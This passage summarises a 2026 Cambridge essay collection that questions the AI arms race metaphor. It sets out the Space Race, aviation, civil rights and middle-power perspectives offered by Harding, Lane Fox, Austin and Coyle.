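*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays published in June by Cambridge University's AI & Geopolitics Project, offers alternatives to the metaphor. The project's director, Verity Harding, previously head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, fears that leaders who believe in a race with no known finish line will follow one rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises her essay and three others.

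Harding would compare AI to the Space Race, because diplomats turned that rivalry into a set of international rules. The AI Action Plan uses the same history to argue that America must win again, but Harding's reading has a good basis. In 1967, two years before the Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim territory on the Moon. They were still racing at the time, which suggests that governments can cooperate without giving up the language of competition. Trump and Xi's dialogue on AI is a modest example of such cooperation.

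Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, prefers to compare AI to aviation, where companies test every new tool and the whole industry learns from accidents. Aviation is a good model for rules within one country, but it fits less well between rivals. An airline has no strategic reason to worry when a foreign airline becomes safer, whereas a method for making AI more reliable could also make a foreign army's AI more useful.

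Roy Austin, a civil rights lawyer at Howard University, worries that a race would erode civil rights and wants excluded communities to help design AI. The economist Diane Coyle writes about "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China. The race metaphor makes it seem that they must choose a side, but they would do better to work out what their own economies need. A country like Britain or Japan is unlikely to lead at the frontier, but it can decide which foreign models its hospitals use, how to check them and what to do if the supplier cuts off access.
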